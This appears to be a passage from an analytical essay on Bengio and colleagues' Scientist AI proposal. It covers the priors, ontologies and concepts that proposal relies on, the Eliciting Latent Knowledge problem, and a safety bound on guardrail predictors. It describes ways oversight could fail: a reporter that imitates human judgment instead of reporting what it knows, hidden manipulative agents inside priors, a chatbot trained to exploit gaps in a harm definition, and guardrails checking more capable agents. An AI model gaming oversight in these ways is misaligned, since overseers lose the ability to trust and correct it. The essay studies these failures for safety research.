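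Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images whose real factors they knew. They tried six methods with six settings each, and ran each setting with 50 random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. They found no reliable way to recognize good models without knowing the real factors. The setting that worked best on one dataset by one measure matched or beat a random choice only 55% of the time when they tried it on another dataset by another measure.

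The task may still be possible despite the theorem, as both the original paper and its longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), point out. Real data may have structure that a program can exploit if somebody builds in the right assumptions. The field of causal representation learning studies which assumptions are enough. Many of its results use data from before and after a change. Suppose a befriending scheme reaches some users and not others, which doubles the standard deviation of loneliness and leaves stress unchanged. In the first model, one variable has changed and the two are still independent. In the second, both variables now vary more, and they have a correlation of 0.6. If we assume that the scheme acted on a single latent variable, the first model is right.

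In 2023 Chandler Squires and colleagues proved that, in linear models, one such intervention on each latent variable is enough to recover the variables and the causal relations between them, up to their order and scale. In the worst case, fewer interventions are not enough. This is progress, but it relies on an assumption about the interventions to settle what the data couldn't. An intervention scheme that acted on overall distress alone would have favored the second model. The recovered variables also come without names, so somebody still has to decide that one of them is what people mean by "loneliness".

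### Matching a question to a model

When people question a predictor, they need its internal variables to correspond to their words. AI safety researchers call the task of finding this correspondence ontology identification. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described an early version of this problem for agents. A programmer might tell an agent with a classical model of physics to keep a room at a certain temperature, defining temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning.

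De Blanc proposed translating the goal by finding the best map between the old model and the new one. In his test case, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that there are five. De Blanc's program searched for probabilities linking each new position to the old ones, so that each model could predict movements and observations in the other with the least error. The best map matched the ends exactly, which preserved the goal, and split the middle position about equally between the two old middle ones.

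The agent could see when it was at either end, which helped determine the map. No such observation helps map a concept like harm if the harm leaves no trace in the data. De Blanc also describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. His program found its best map by trying ten random starting points.

The 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center, applies the problem to a predictor that has learned its own concepts. In its example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI may have represented the theft to predict the video, but a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe. The report examines whether we could train a second program, a "reporter", to answer questions about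 the diamond from the AI's internal variables.

The natural method is to train the reporter on cases where people know the answer. This could produce a reporter that translates the AI's variables into human terms, or one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers whenever people judge the training cases correctly, but different answers about the thief's photograph. Christiano and colleagues worried that training might favor the imitation of human judgment, because translation becomes more complicated as the AI's concepts diverge from ours. They considered many ways to prevent this and described how each might fail.

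A chatbot's guardrail could fail in the same way. Reviewers might label thousands of conversations correctly from the transcripts, and a reporter could learn to predict their labels. If a user sounds cheerful while losing touch with everyone else, that reporter would label the conversation harmless even if the predictor had represented the user's growing isolation. Scientist AI would state its latent variables as ordinary sentences, so people could read the questions, but this alone wouldn't show that the answers mean what people think they mean.

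### The case for shared concepts

The problem would be much smaller if good learners ended up with the same concepts anyway. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a physical system have no noticeable effect far away, so a few summaries, such as a gas's temperature, contain nearly all the information a distant observer can use. Many kinds of minds should therefore learn those summaries.

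Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone

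Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium. Temperature satisfies mediation because it accounts for what the regions have in common, and redundancy because measuring either region reveals it. The theorem shows that if Λ is natural, it is a function of any latent variable Bob could use to explain what X₁ and X₂ share. Bob's variable must carry all the information they have in common, and Λ is part of that information. Conversely, Alice can guarantee a translation only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, because Bob could use either one as his latent variable.

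The result also holds approximately, which matters because exact cases are rare. If a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 100%, the second 1,000 tosses almost always show whether most of the first 1,000 landed heads. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss.

Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist. If a user's dependence on the chatbot showed up both in the messages and in how often the user sees friends, as it might, it would nearly meet the redundancy condition. But if the user hides the dependence in the messages, the messages don't determine it, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also doesn't remove the problem that Locatello and colleagues found. Loneliness and stress translate perfectly into overall distress and relative loneliness, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either pair. As Wentworth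 and Lorell acknowledge, people would still have to find out which words go with which latent variables.

Eliezer Yudkowsky holds the opposing view, and mostly expects AI systems to have concepts alien to ours in the places that matter. Wentworth has given this view a probability of perhaps 10–20%. Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons, but he expects larger differences for concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works, such as "easy to understand". Harm looks like a hard case on this view, because what harms people depends partly on what they feel and want. Others reply that an AI has to represent what people want to predict what they do.

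### Tests of convergence

Some of the evidence comes from representations, the lists of numbers that neural networks convert their inputs into. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggested that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for only a few, because larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and because the networks' bias towards simple solutions narrows the choice further.

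Their mathematical argument concerns networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together. Under certain conditions, such a network gives two observations a and b a similarity of

log( P(a and b occur close together) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

plus a constant. If pictures and sentences each record every event one-to-one, switching from pictures to sentences only renames the events. It leaves these probabilities unchanged, so both networks should learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, however, and a picture can't easily convey a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues also admit that researchers often try to make AI resemble people, which could produce convergence for reasons unrelated to reality.

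To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues compared language models with image models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten most similar pictures according to the image model, and the ten whose captions were most similar according to the language model. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning the two lists shared about 1.6 of their ten entries, compared with about 0.1 entries expected by chance. They left open whether the shortfall from 1 was noise or a real difference.

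Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. They estimated this effect by shuffling which caption belonged to which picture. Correcting for it lowered the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall structure, but left it near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbor measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks' representations increasingly match in which things are close to each other but not in how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure also differ in what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

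The agreement about neighbors was also coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million captioned pictures as possible neighbors. With 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. With millions, the closest match may be a car in the same pose for an image model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or fewer than one shared neighbor in a hundred. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with collections this large, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop.

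When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of pictures, the agreement between images and text held steady. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that Gröger and colleagues found was probably about broad categories too. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100–250 words. Contrary to the original trend, newer language models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge didn't agree more with image models.

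These results are fairly encouraging for broad categories such as "car" or "conversation", and for agreement among language models, which mostly learn from similar human text. But a guardrail needs finer distinctions, because a user who is recovering and a user who is becoming dependent may have conversations in the same broad category. The tests also used image models rather than people, so they are only indirect evidence about whether an AI's concepts match ours.

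Even if two networks' representations agreed perfectly, both could have the same wrong concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. A variable that responds to dogs and also to some wolves at dusk might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or "dogs or wolves at dusk", with none. Grue is a disjunction of this kind, and so is "harm, or anything that a reviewer would mistake for harm". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models have similar structure but rejects the inference from this to an underlying Platonic reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers have no consensus on what the representations are supposed to be converging to.

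### Concepts that describe and evaluate

Some concepts raise a further difficulty because people use them to describe and judge at the same time. Philosophers call these thick concepts, a term Bernard Williams popularized in 1985. Calling an act "cruel" both describes and condemns it, while calling it "wrong" condemns it without describing much of what happened. "Health", "harm" and "poverty" are thick in many of their uses.

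R. M. Hare thought that a thick concept consists of a neutral description and a separate attitude. If so, a designer could put the description into the world model and leave the attitude to people. John McDowell doubted that the two can be separated this way. In his view, someone who didn't understand the concern behind a word like "cruel" might learn a list of past examples but couldn't tell which new cases the word applied to. A language model trained on enormous numbers of examples seems to weaken this argument, since it can often predict whether people would apply such a word to a new case. But people disagree about many cases, so the designer has to decide whose use of the word the model should predict.

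The philosopher Anna Alexandrova studies the use of such concepts in science. She calls a hypothesis a mixed claim if it states an empirical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is a mixed claim, because researchers can measure well-being only after deciding what it means for a life to go well. Alexandrova recommends that scientists keep such claims but state the value judgments openly, check whether their results survive reasonable disagreement about those judgments, and consult the people affected.

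Suppose a household has an income of $10,000 a year in a country where the median is $20,000. It counts as poor under both a fixed poverty line of $12,000 and a relative line of 60% of the median. If everyone's income doubles and prices stay the same, the household's $20,000 puts it above the fixed line but below the relative line, which has risen to $24,000. Even a model that predicted every income perfectly couldn't predict the poverty rate until somebody chose between the definitions. That choice depends partly on whether they think falling behind other people is bad in itself.

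### Cost as a proxy for medical need

Designers often avoid defining a thick concept by predicting something easier to measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this type were applied to about 200 million people a year. The extra care was meant for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

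The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically, and doctors considered whether to enroll those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients had received less care than White patients with the same illnesses, partly because they had less access to it, so their care had cost less. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients but only 12% higher costs.

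Someone who simply checked the program's membership could easily have missed this disparity. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 18% of those who qualified automatically, so they seemed well represented. To measure the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until no such swaps were possible. The share of Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

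That figure measures the size of the gap and doesn't come from a corrected algorithm. The researchers also trained new algorithms on the same kind of data, using the same general method and changing only the target, which is the variable that stands for need. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, the share was 26.7%.

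More data about each patient wouldn't necessarily have helped. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that extra information can make a model better at predicting a proxy but worse at predicting what people care about. Its main example uses arrests as a proxy for crime. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from a heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, because the police there catch more offenders, but is more likely to be arrested again. If the area itself has little effect on crime, a model that takes it into account predicts arrests more accurately and future crimes less accurately.

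Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In a linear model, designers should leave out a piece of information if, given everything else in the model, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the real outcome, or the reverse. They can calculate its correlation with the proxy from the data, but they usually have to make assumptions about its correlation with the real outcome, because they couldn't measure that outcome. If the proxy differs from the real outcome only by random noise, extra information generally helps.

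*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a tool called AEquity to the hospital case. AEquity compares possible targets and can identify the least biased one from a sample of 1,024 patients. Somebody has to propose the targets first, and illness is open to interpretation. A count of chronic conditions gives high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. It also doesn't show who would gain most from extra care, which health systems assume is the patients with the greatest need. The program may be unable to help some of the sickest patients, while it might spare others with a single condition years of illness. Predicting illness instead of cost brings the algorithm much closer to what most people mean by need, but doctors and patients could still disagree about which of these people needs a place in the program more.

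## What Scientist AI assumes about its prior, theories and language

Scientist AI would need a prior, a hypothesis space and an ontology broad enough for almost any question about the world. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues covers these choices in a few paragraphs. The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues states them as numbered definitions, requirements and assumptions, so readers can check how much of the system's safety depends on each.

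### From raw text to a released answer

Software first rewrites raw text as statements that are either true or false, a step called epistemic contextualization. If a website contains the claim that the Earth is flat, the software records that the claim appeared there on a certain date and leaves open whether it is true. Only direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven statements enter the dataset as facts. The 2026 paper lists requirements for this software but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

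A neural network, the predictor, then learns to estimate the probability of y given x. Its training objective reaches zero only when every estimate equals the posterior probability under the chosen prior and a fixed dataset. For hard questions, another component, the Explainer, generates statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates the probability that each is true. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the predictor has to be neutral, because it can reject misleading statements.

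The scaffold, which is ordinary code around the predictor, uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. If the whole system has a goal, such as avoiding harm, the goal should be in this code, where people can inspect it.

### The neutral prior

The 2025 proposal uses a simplicity prior, which favors theories with shorter descriptions "in some chosen language". Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question but leave it open, along with whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about the choice of theories. The 2026 paper calls for a prior that is "broad and epistemically neutral", with description length as an example. Theories may use English, mathematics and computer code, but the paper doesn't specify which encoding to use when measuring their length. The choice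 of encoding can outweigh a lot of evidence, despite the invariance theorem.

The 2025 proposal relies on description length to make hidden agendas unlikely. A theory that includes a hidden agent with goals needs extra bits to describe the agent, and ten extra bits divide its prior by 1,024. But in a language with a primitive for "agent that pursues a goal", the same addition might take only three bits and divide the prior by 8. The model will need a concept like this anyway, because much of its data comes from people who make plans and deceive each other. Once a theory contains the concept, adding another agent takes few extra bits. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a network that uses computing power on an agent's long-term plans would have less left for accurate predictions. This argument is about the network's limits, so it would apply under any prior. They say the threat needs more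 research.

The 2026 paper instead argues that a posterior can include theories about malicious agents without having goals of its own, just as a detective can understand a murderer. If such a theory had a high posterior, people could discover it by asking for explanations. The theory would also raise the predicted risk of harm, so the guardrail would block more. This argument is convincing for theories that correctly predict what a malicious agent will do, but it doesn't address Paul Christiano's worry about manipulative theories in universal priors. Those theories could lower the predicted risk just when there is danger.

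Limited computing power also changes the prior in practice. The network has to estimate how well each theory fits the data, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to underestimate the fit of theories that require a lot of calculation. For large molecules, it would favor the approximate rules of chemistry over the more accurate equations of quantum physics. This preference is sensible for everyday predictions, but nobody chooses how strong it is, and it could also lead the network to underrate a theory in which a chatbot does harm through thousands of small effects on a user's friendships.

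### What consequence-invariance rules out

The 2026 paper tries to define mathematically what it means for a predictor to have no preference about the effects of its answers. Imagine a list of possible worlds, each with a prior probability. A shuffle, σ, exchanges worlds with each other in a way that preserves the prior probability of every event and leaves the past as it is. The past includes the dataset, and the paper puts the theories there too. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

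Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every shuffle σ and every question in its range

Here σy is the statement y becomes after the shuffle. If the prior can't distinguish two futures, the predictor has to treat them alike.

The exact posterior always has this property. The data D belong to the past, so no shuffle moves them, and every shuffle preserves prior probabilities. Therefore

P(σy | σx, D) = P(σy, σx, D) / P(σx, D) = P(y, x, D) / P(x, D) = P(y | x, D)

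This proof works for any prior, however slanted. The uniform, Jeffreys and half-and-half priors predict different risks for the chatbot, but all three posteriors are consequence-invariant. Consequence-invariance can't show which of them is neutral, because the shuffles don't change the theories or their priors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it provides neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior".

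An example in the paper shows both what the property achieves and where it stops. A marker moves one step left or right along a line. The chance that it moves right equals whatever probability the system announces, as long as this is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in that range is accurate, so a demand for accuracy wouldn't stop a predictor from steering the marker. If the prior treats all possible sets of announcements as equally likely, a shuffle can exchange left and right, and an invariant predictor has to satisfy

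Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z)

A predictor that steers the marker to +5 from anywhere would output 75% at every position below 5, including 3 and −3. But if it outputs 75% at 3, the equation requires 25% at −3, so no invariant predictor can steer this way. An invariant predictor could still steer the marker to 0, because that policy is its own mirror image.

A footnote then considers a prior that assigns probability 1 to the system making one particular set of accurate announcements, which could be the set that brings the marker to +5. The posterior also assigns that set probability 1 and, by the proof above, is consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition of invariance the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior.

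Consequence-invariance is more useful as a training rule that forbids rewarding, ranking or selecting predictors because of what their answers would cause. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between versions of the predictor according to how their forecasts turned out after release. People can still add results they observe later to the dataset for a new training run. Bengio and colleagues admit that the formal property is hard to test from a system's behavior, and that they haven't fully worked out how it relates to the training rule.

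Some forecasts help to make themselves true. Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of failing if the system announces a risk of failure above 50%, because customers will withdraw their money, and a 10% chance otherwise. Announcing either 10% or 90% would be accurate. The predictor only estimates probabilities such as that of failure if the system announces 10%, each of which has one correct value. The scaffold's code then picks the announcement by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as choosing the one with less predicted harm, so the predictor doesn't need a preference for a solvent bank.

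### A correct theory somewhere in the space

The 2026 paper assumes realizability, meaning that its space of theories contains at least one correct theory, and it gives every theory in the space a positive prior. Each theory is a causal model, a program that specifies which variables affect which others and how. A theory is correct only if the prior, conditioned on that theory, gives every event its true probability.

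To support this, Bengio and colleagues cite the generality of their language and the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation. They infer that the language can express every known scientific model. That is plausible, but the requirement is stronger. Known scientific models are approximate and cover limited domains, while a correct theory has to give exact probabilities for everything, including which data people collect. The Church–Turing thesis is about calculations and doesn't imply that any program matches the world this closely.

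The paper also requires every future event to follow a causal mechanism that already operates in the past, so that the laws of nature don't change after training. The theory that chatbot conversations become harmful from the 26th on meets this requirement. A single mechanism can take the number of earlier conversations as an input and produce harm only once that number reaches 25. The same mechanism governs the first 25 conversations, so it already operates in the past.

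In practice, the predictor can use only the theories its training finds. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher can measure the height of any spot she visits, but she can't rule out a higher peak elsewhere unless she visits every spot. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses, so that it at least considers what people have already proposed. This would help with the chatbot if psychologists have written about slowly growing dependence, though not with a kind of harm that nobody has described.

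### Which statements can be true

The system's ontology consists of statements in ordinary language, mathematics and code. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is valid because it is either true or false. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not valid, so the software has to rewrite them. For example, it can turn the opinion about red into a factual claim about a person, such as "Yoshua prefers the color red over others".

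"Torture is wrong" is a harder case, since philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true at all. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can agree on whether a particular person said it, so recording the remark doesn't require settling that dispute. They add that Scientist AI isn't guaranteed to find moral truths even if they exist.

This reply works for the records but not for the latent variables. Whenever a record shows that somebody claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible explanations. "The Earth is flat" therefore gets a variable for its truth, while "Red is the best color" doesn't. Someone has to decide how to treat "torture is wrong" and "the chatbot harmed her", the second of which both describes and judges.

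Designers also decide which records count as facts. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host suggested that a database of verified truths would alarm people trained in the humanities. Bengio replied that a small percentage of errors wouldn't matter much, and that many of the facts would be computer-checked proofs and the results of running programs. He said the main purpose of these facts is to teach the network the form for stating a fact. People can then use that form to ask about psychology or politics, where verified facts are scarce.

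The network would therefore have to generalize a distinction from mathematics and science to human affairs. When the host asked whether this might fail completely, Bengio said that a failure would show up as low confidence. That would be safe, but the 2026 paper itself warns that a network's quick answers can be brittle on unfamiliar inputs, and the network may still give those answers with confidence.

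Two further assumptions concern meaning. One is that the theories with the highest posteriors will explain what people say largely by facts about the world. Suppose 1,000 people report that a bridge is closed. If explaining each report separately takes 5 bits, the total is 5,000. A theory in which the bridge really is closed might take 20 bits for the closure and half a bit for each report, or 520 in all, which makes it far more probable. But a false rumor could explain the same reports in almost as few bits. If the rumor takes 23 bits to describe instead of 20, the odds in favor of a real closure are only 8 to 1. Traffic data would soon show whether the bridge is closed, but there may be no such data about a harm that reviewers consistently overlook.

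The other assumption is that the predictor will interpret statements as people intend them. Bengio and colleagues expect this because each word has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements across the whole dataset. If a word is still ambiguous, the predictor should spread its probability over the possible meanings. They describe both assumptions as premises to test, for example by checking whether translating a question changes the answer. They also accept that their design only partly solves the problem of matching a model's concepts to human ones, because the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words.

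### Who defines harm

The guardrail needs a definition of the harmful event, which the paper calls H. Its examples include an AI system escaping human oversight and a chatbot causing severe mental-health harm to many users. Designers choose H, and they also set the limit for a single release and another for the system's total effect over time. The guardrail measures an increase in risk by the change in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), between withholding an answer and releasing it. With natural logarithms and a limit of 0.5, it would treat three increases as follows:

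| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.69 | withhold |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | withhold |
| 30% | 40% | 0.44 | release |

The guardrail withholds an answer that would add one case of harm per million, but releases one that would add 100,000. A limit on the number of extra cases would release the first answer and withhold the second. The choice of scale is therefore partly a judgment about which increases in risk matter. Designers can also, according to the paper, treat all probabilities below a chosen floor as equal, which could change the decision in the first row. The method also assumes that withholding is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis, and a chatbot that stops replying to a user in crisis is surely one of them.

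They don't try to resolve the "very difficult normative question" of what H should be. They think a definition that could withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. But they say the definition of H doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. If designers trained an agent to avoid H, it could learn to exploit any gap in the definition. The predictor gets no reward for avoiding H, so its training doesn't encourage it to exploit such gaps.

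This is a good reason to keep H out of the training reward, but H still affects training because the paper requires some minimum weight on questions about H. H therefore influences which errors training corrects, though it doesn't change the posterior that the predictor aims for. If H leaves out dependence, training may neglect questions about dependence, and the predictor may answer them badly when a later designer adds dependence to H.

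The guardrail may also have to check a system that does exploit gaps in H. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep users talking and to avoid replies that the guardrail blocks. If H covers injuries but not dependence, training will favor replies that make users dependent. The guardrail can let all of these replies through even if the predictor estimates the risk of H perfectly.

Uncertainty about what H means can fill some gaps. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it would be foolish to require a mathematical formula for harm, and that a system unsure how to interpret "harm" will hedge. Suppose a conversation has a 0.2% risk of injury, and a 15% risk of harm if dependence also counts as harm. If the predictor gives the broader meaning a probability of 30%, the average risk is 4.6%, which is above the 1% limit in the earlier chatbot example. If it gives that meaning 5%, the average is 0.94%,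 and the conversation goes ahead. Data from more conversations would improve the two risk estimates but wouldn't show what the designers meant by "harm". The 2025 proposal also mentions a stricter rule that blocks an action if it is plausibly harmful under any reasonable interpretation, though someone would have to decide which interpretations are reasonable.

### The safety bound

Training never reaches the exact posterior, so it might produce a predictor whose errors are dangerous. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing through its own guardrail, raise the log-odds of H by more than the limit on the system's total effect. Its main theorem is

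probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The paper groups predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. The proof applies both limits to each band and adds up the results. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice, so the theorem is reassuring only to the extent that there are good reasons to think both are small.

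Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training receives no signal about consequences. They expect R to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, harm requires a guardrail to misjudge 100 critical turns in conversations with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the 1% illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

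But a single cause can produce thousands of errors in one network. In the earlier network with a single unit and four possible inputs, independent errors would give the rule "never harmful" a probability of about 6%. With random weights, that rule and "always harmful" each have a probability of 27.7%, so the network is biased toward constant rules. If a predictor gives the same answer to every question about harm, the guardrail would find no difference in risk with and without a release, and so would block nothing. This doesn't matter much if the system only publishes uninformative predictions, but a guardrail checking a harmful chatbot would approve every reply. Training should correct such a predictor, but R is the worst share of dangerous predictors in any band, including bands far from the posterior. An appendix acknowledges that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the errors that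 matter lie in directions where networks vary easily. Researchers can search narrow bands for dangerous predictors, but the paper notes that this could only refute the claim that they are rare.

The distribution of random starting weights in this argument is separate from the prior over theories. It determines where training begins, while the prior helps determine the posterior that the network is trained to approximate. If designers change the prior, that posterior changes even if the network starts with the same weights. The rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks is therefore no evidence that the prior is good.

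The bound also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, not the true probability. In the chatbot example, a model without the delayed-harm theory gives the 26th conversation a 0.14% risk of harm. If that theory is true, harm is certain, but a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would still output 0.14%, and the theorem would use the same figure to determine whether that predictor is dangerous. More computing power brings the predictor closer to the posterior without making the posterior more accurate. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. The theorems also leave out the possibility that someone designs the prior or selects the data to steer people towards harm.

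### From predictor to agent

Critics of the 2025 proposal objected that a system that assumes its answers have no effect will make wrong predictions about a world in which people act on those answers. The 2026 design largely avoids this error by asking what would happen if the system gave a particular answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem.

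Another objection is that a scientist has to run experiments, because passive observation often can't distinguish causes from correlations. In the 2025 proposal, the system estimates which experiment would reduce its uncertainty most, and people carry it out. In the 2026 paper, the scaffold can also search databases and use other tools. These replies show that the predictor doesn't need goals to learn from experiments, but a company may still prefer an agent that runs its own experiments if that agent learns faster.

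Critics also doubt that a guardrail can control an agent more intelligent than itself. Bengio and colleagues agreed in 2025 that the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent. In the interview, Bengio suggested that the guardrail could use less computing power than the agent because predicting harm is a narrower task. This may be true for familiar harms, but judging a complicated plan requires most of the agent's understanding.

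People could easily turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then taking the action most likely to succeed. This possibility was raised as an objection to Scientist AI, but it is now part of the plan. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he had put too much emphasis on systems without agency, and that he now wants to build agents from the predictor with the same kind of safety guarantees. The agent would look for actions likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover such agents, and the paper leaves them for later work.

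Choosing between actions makes the predictor's errors more dangerous. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 actions, and the predictor wrongly rates ten harmful ones as safe. If those ten also serve the user's goal best, the agent will choose one of them, even though the predictor is wrong about only 1% of the actions. Bengio proposes using the same network to choose actions and predict harm, and training it to avoid actions whose risk it can't estimate reliably. This should help with errors the network can detect. But if the model lacks the delayed-harm theory, the network may confidently underestimate the risk.

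The guarantees also apply only to a predictor trained from random weights, and training a large one would cost as much as training a leading language model. LawZero plans to train small models this way and to adapt existing language models to the new objective. Bengio expects the adapted models to be more honest, but he accepts that the mathematical guarantees don't cover them.

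## Whether choosing these ingredients specifies values

Scientist AI has no goals by design, but its designers still have to choose a prior, a hypothesis space and an ontology. A critic could argue that this choice brings values back in:

1. Data do not determine these three ingredients.
2. Different choices give different answers to questions that matter.
3. No value-free reason settles which choice is right.
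4. So by choosing, the designer has specified values.

In the chatbot example, the first two steps are hard to deny. After 20 harmless conversations, the predicted risk is 0.2% under one prior and 4.5% under another, and the log gives no basis for choosing between them. The predictions would converge with enough evidence, but the guardrail has to decide before then. The last two steps are more doubtful, and philosophers of science have debated very similar claims since the 1950s.

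### What "specified values" could mean

The argument doesn't support the claim that the system itself now prefers some outcomes to others, if that is what the critic means. Replacing the Jeffreys prior with the uniform prior raises the predicted risk of harm, but the predictor still gains nothing if the harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues' proof that the exact posterior is indifferent to the effects of its answers holds for any prior.

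A more modest claim is that the designer's values influenced her choices. She might have chosen her half-and-half prior because past records supported it or because she wanted to release the product. This claim is about her reasons, so it depends on whether she had value-free reasons available to her.

Or the critic might mean that the outputs favor some people's interests over others'. This can happen even if the system has no goals and nobody intended it. For example, the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied selected White patients over sicker Black patients. In the chatbot case, a false alarm deprives a lonely user of a conversation, and a missed harm may hurt a vulnerable user much more. A prior that raises or lowers the predicted risk therefore helps one of them and harms the other. That would be true even if the designer had picked the prior at random, so this version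 of the conclusion depends only on the first two steps.

### The cost of being wrong

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that scientists can't do without values. He set aside two familiar points, that scientists use values to choose which problems to study and that they have personal biases. Defenders of value-free science can reply that choosing a problem comes before doing science, and that bias is a failure to do it properly.

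Rudner's own argument concerns the scientific method itself. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that their first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. The overview *Inductive Risk* describes it as one of the strongest arguments against value-free science.

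Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample make it 99.9% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a monkey, but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. Whether the scientist accepts or rejects the batch, her verdict will be wrong for one of them. If she reports the 99.9% probability instead, each can decide according to what is at stake.

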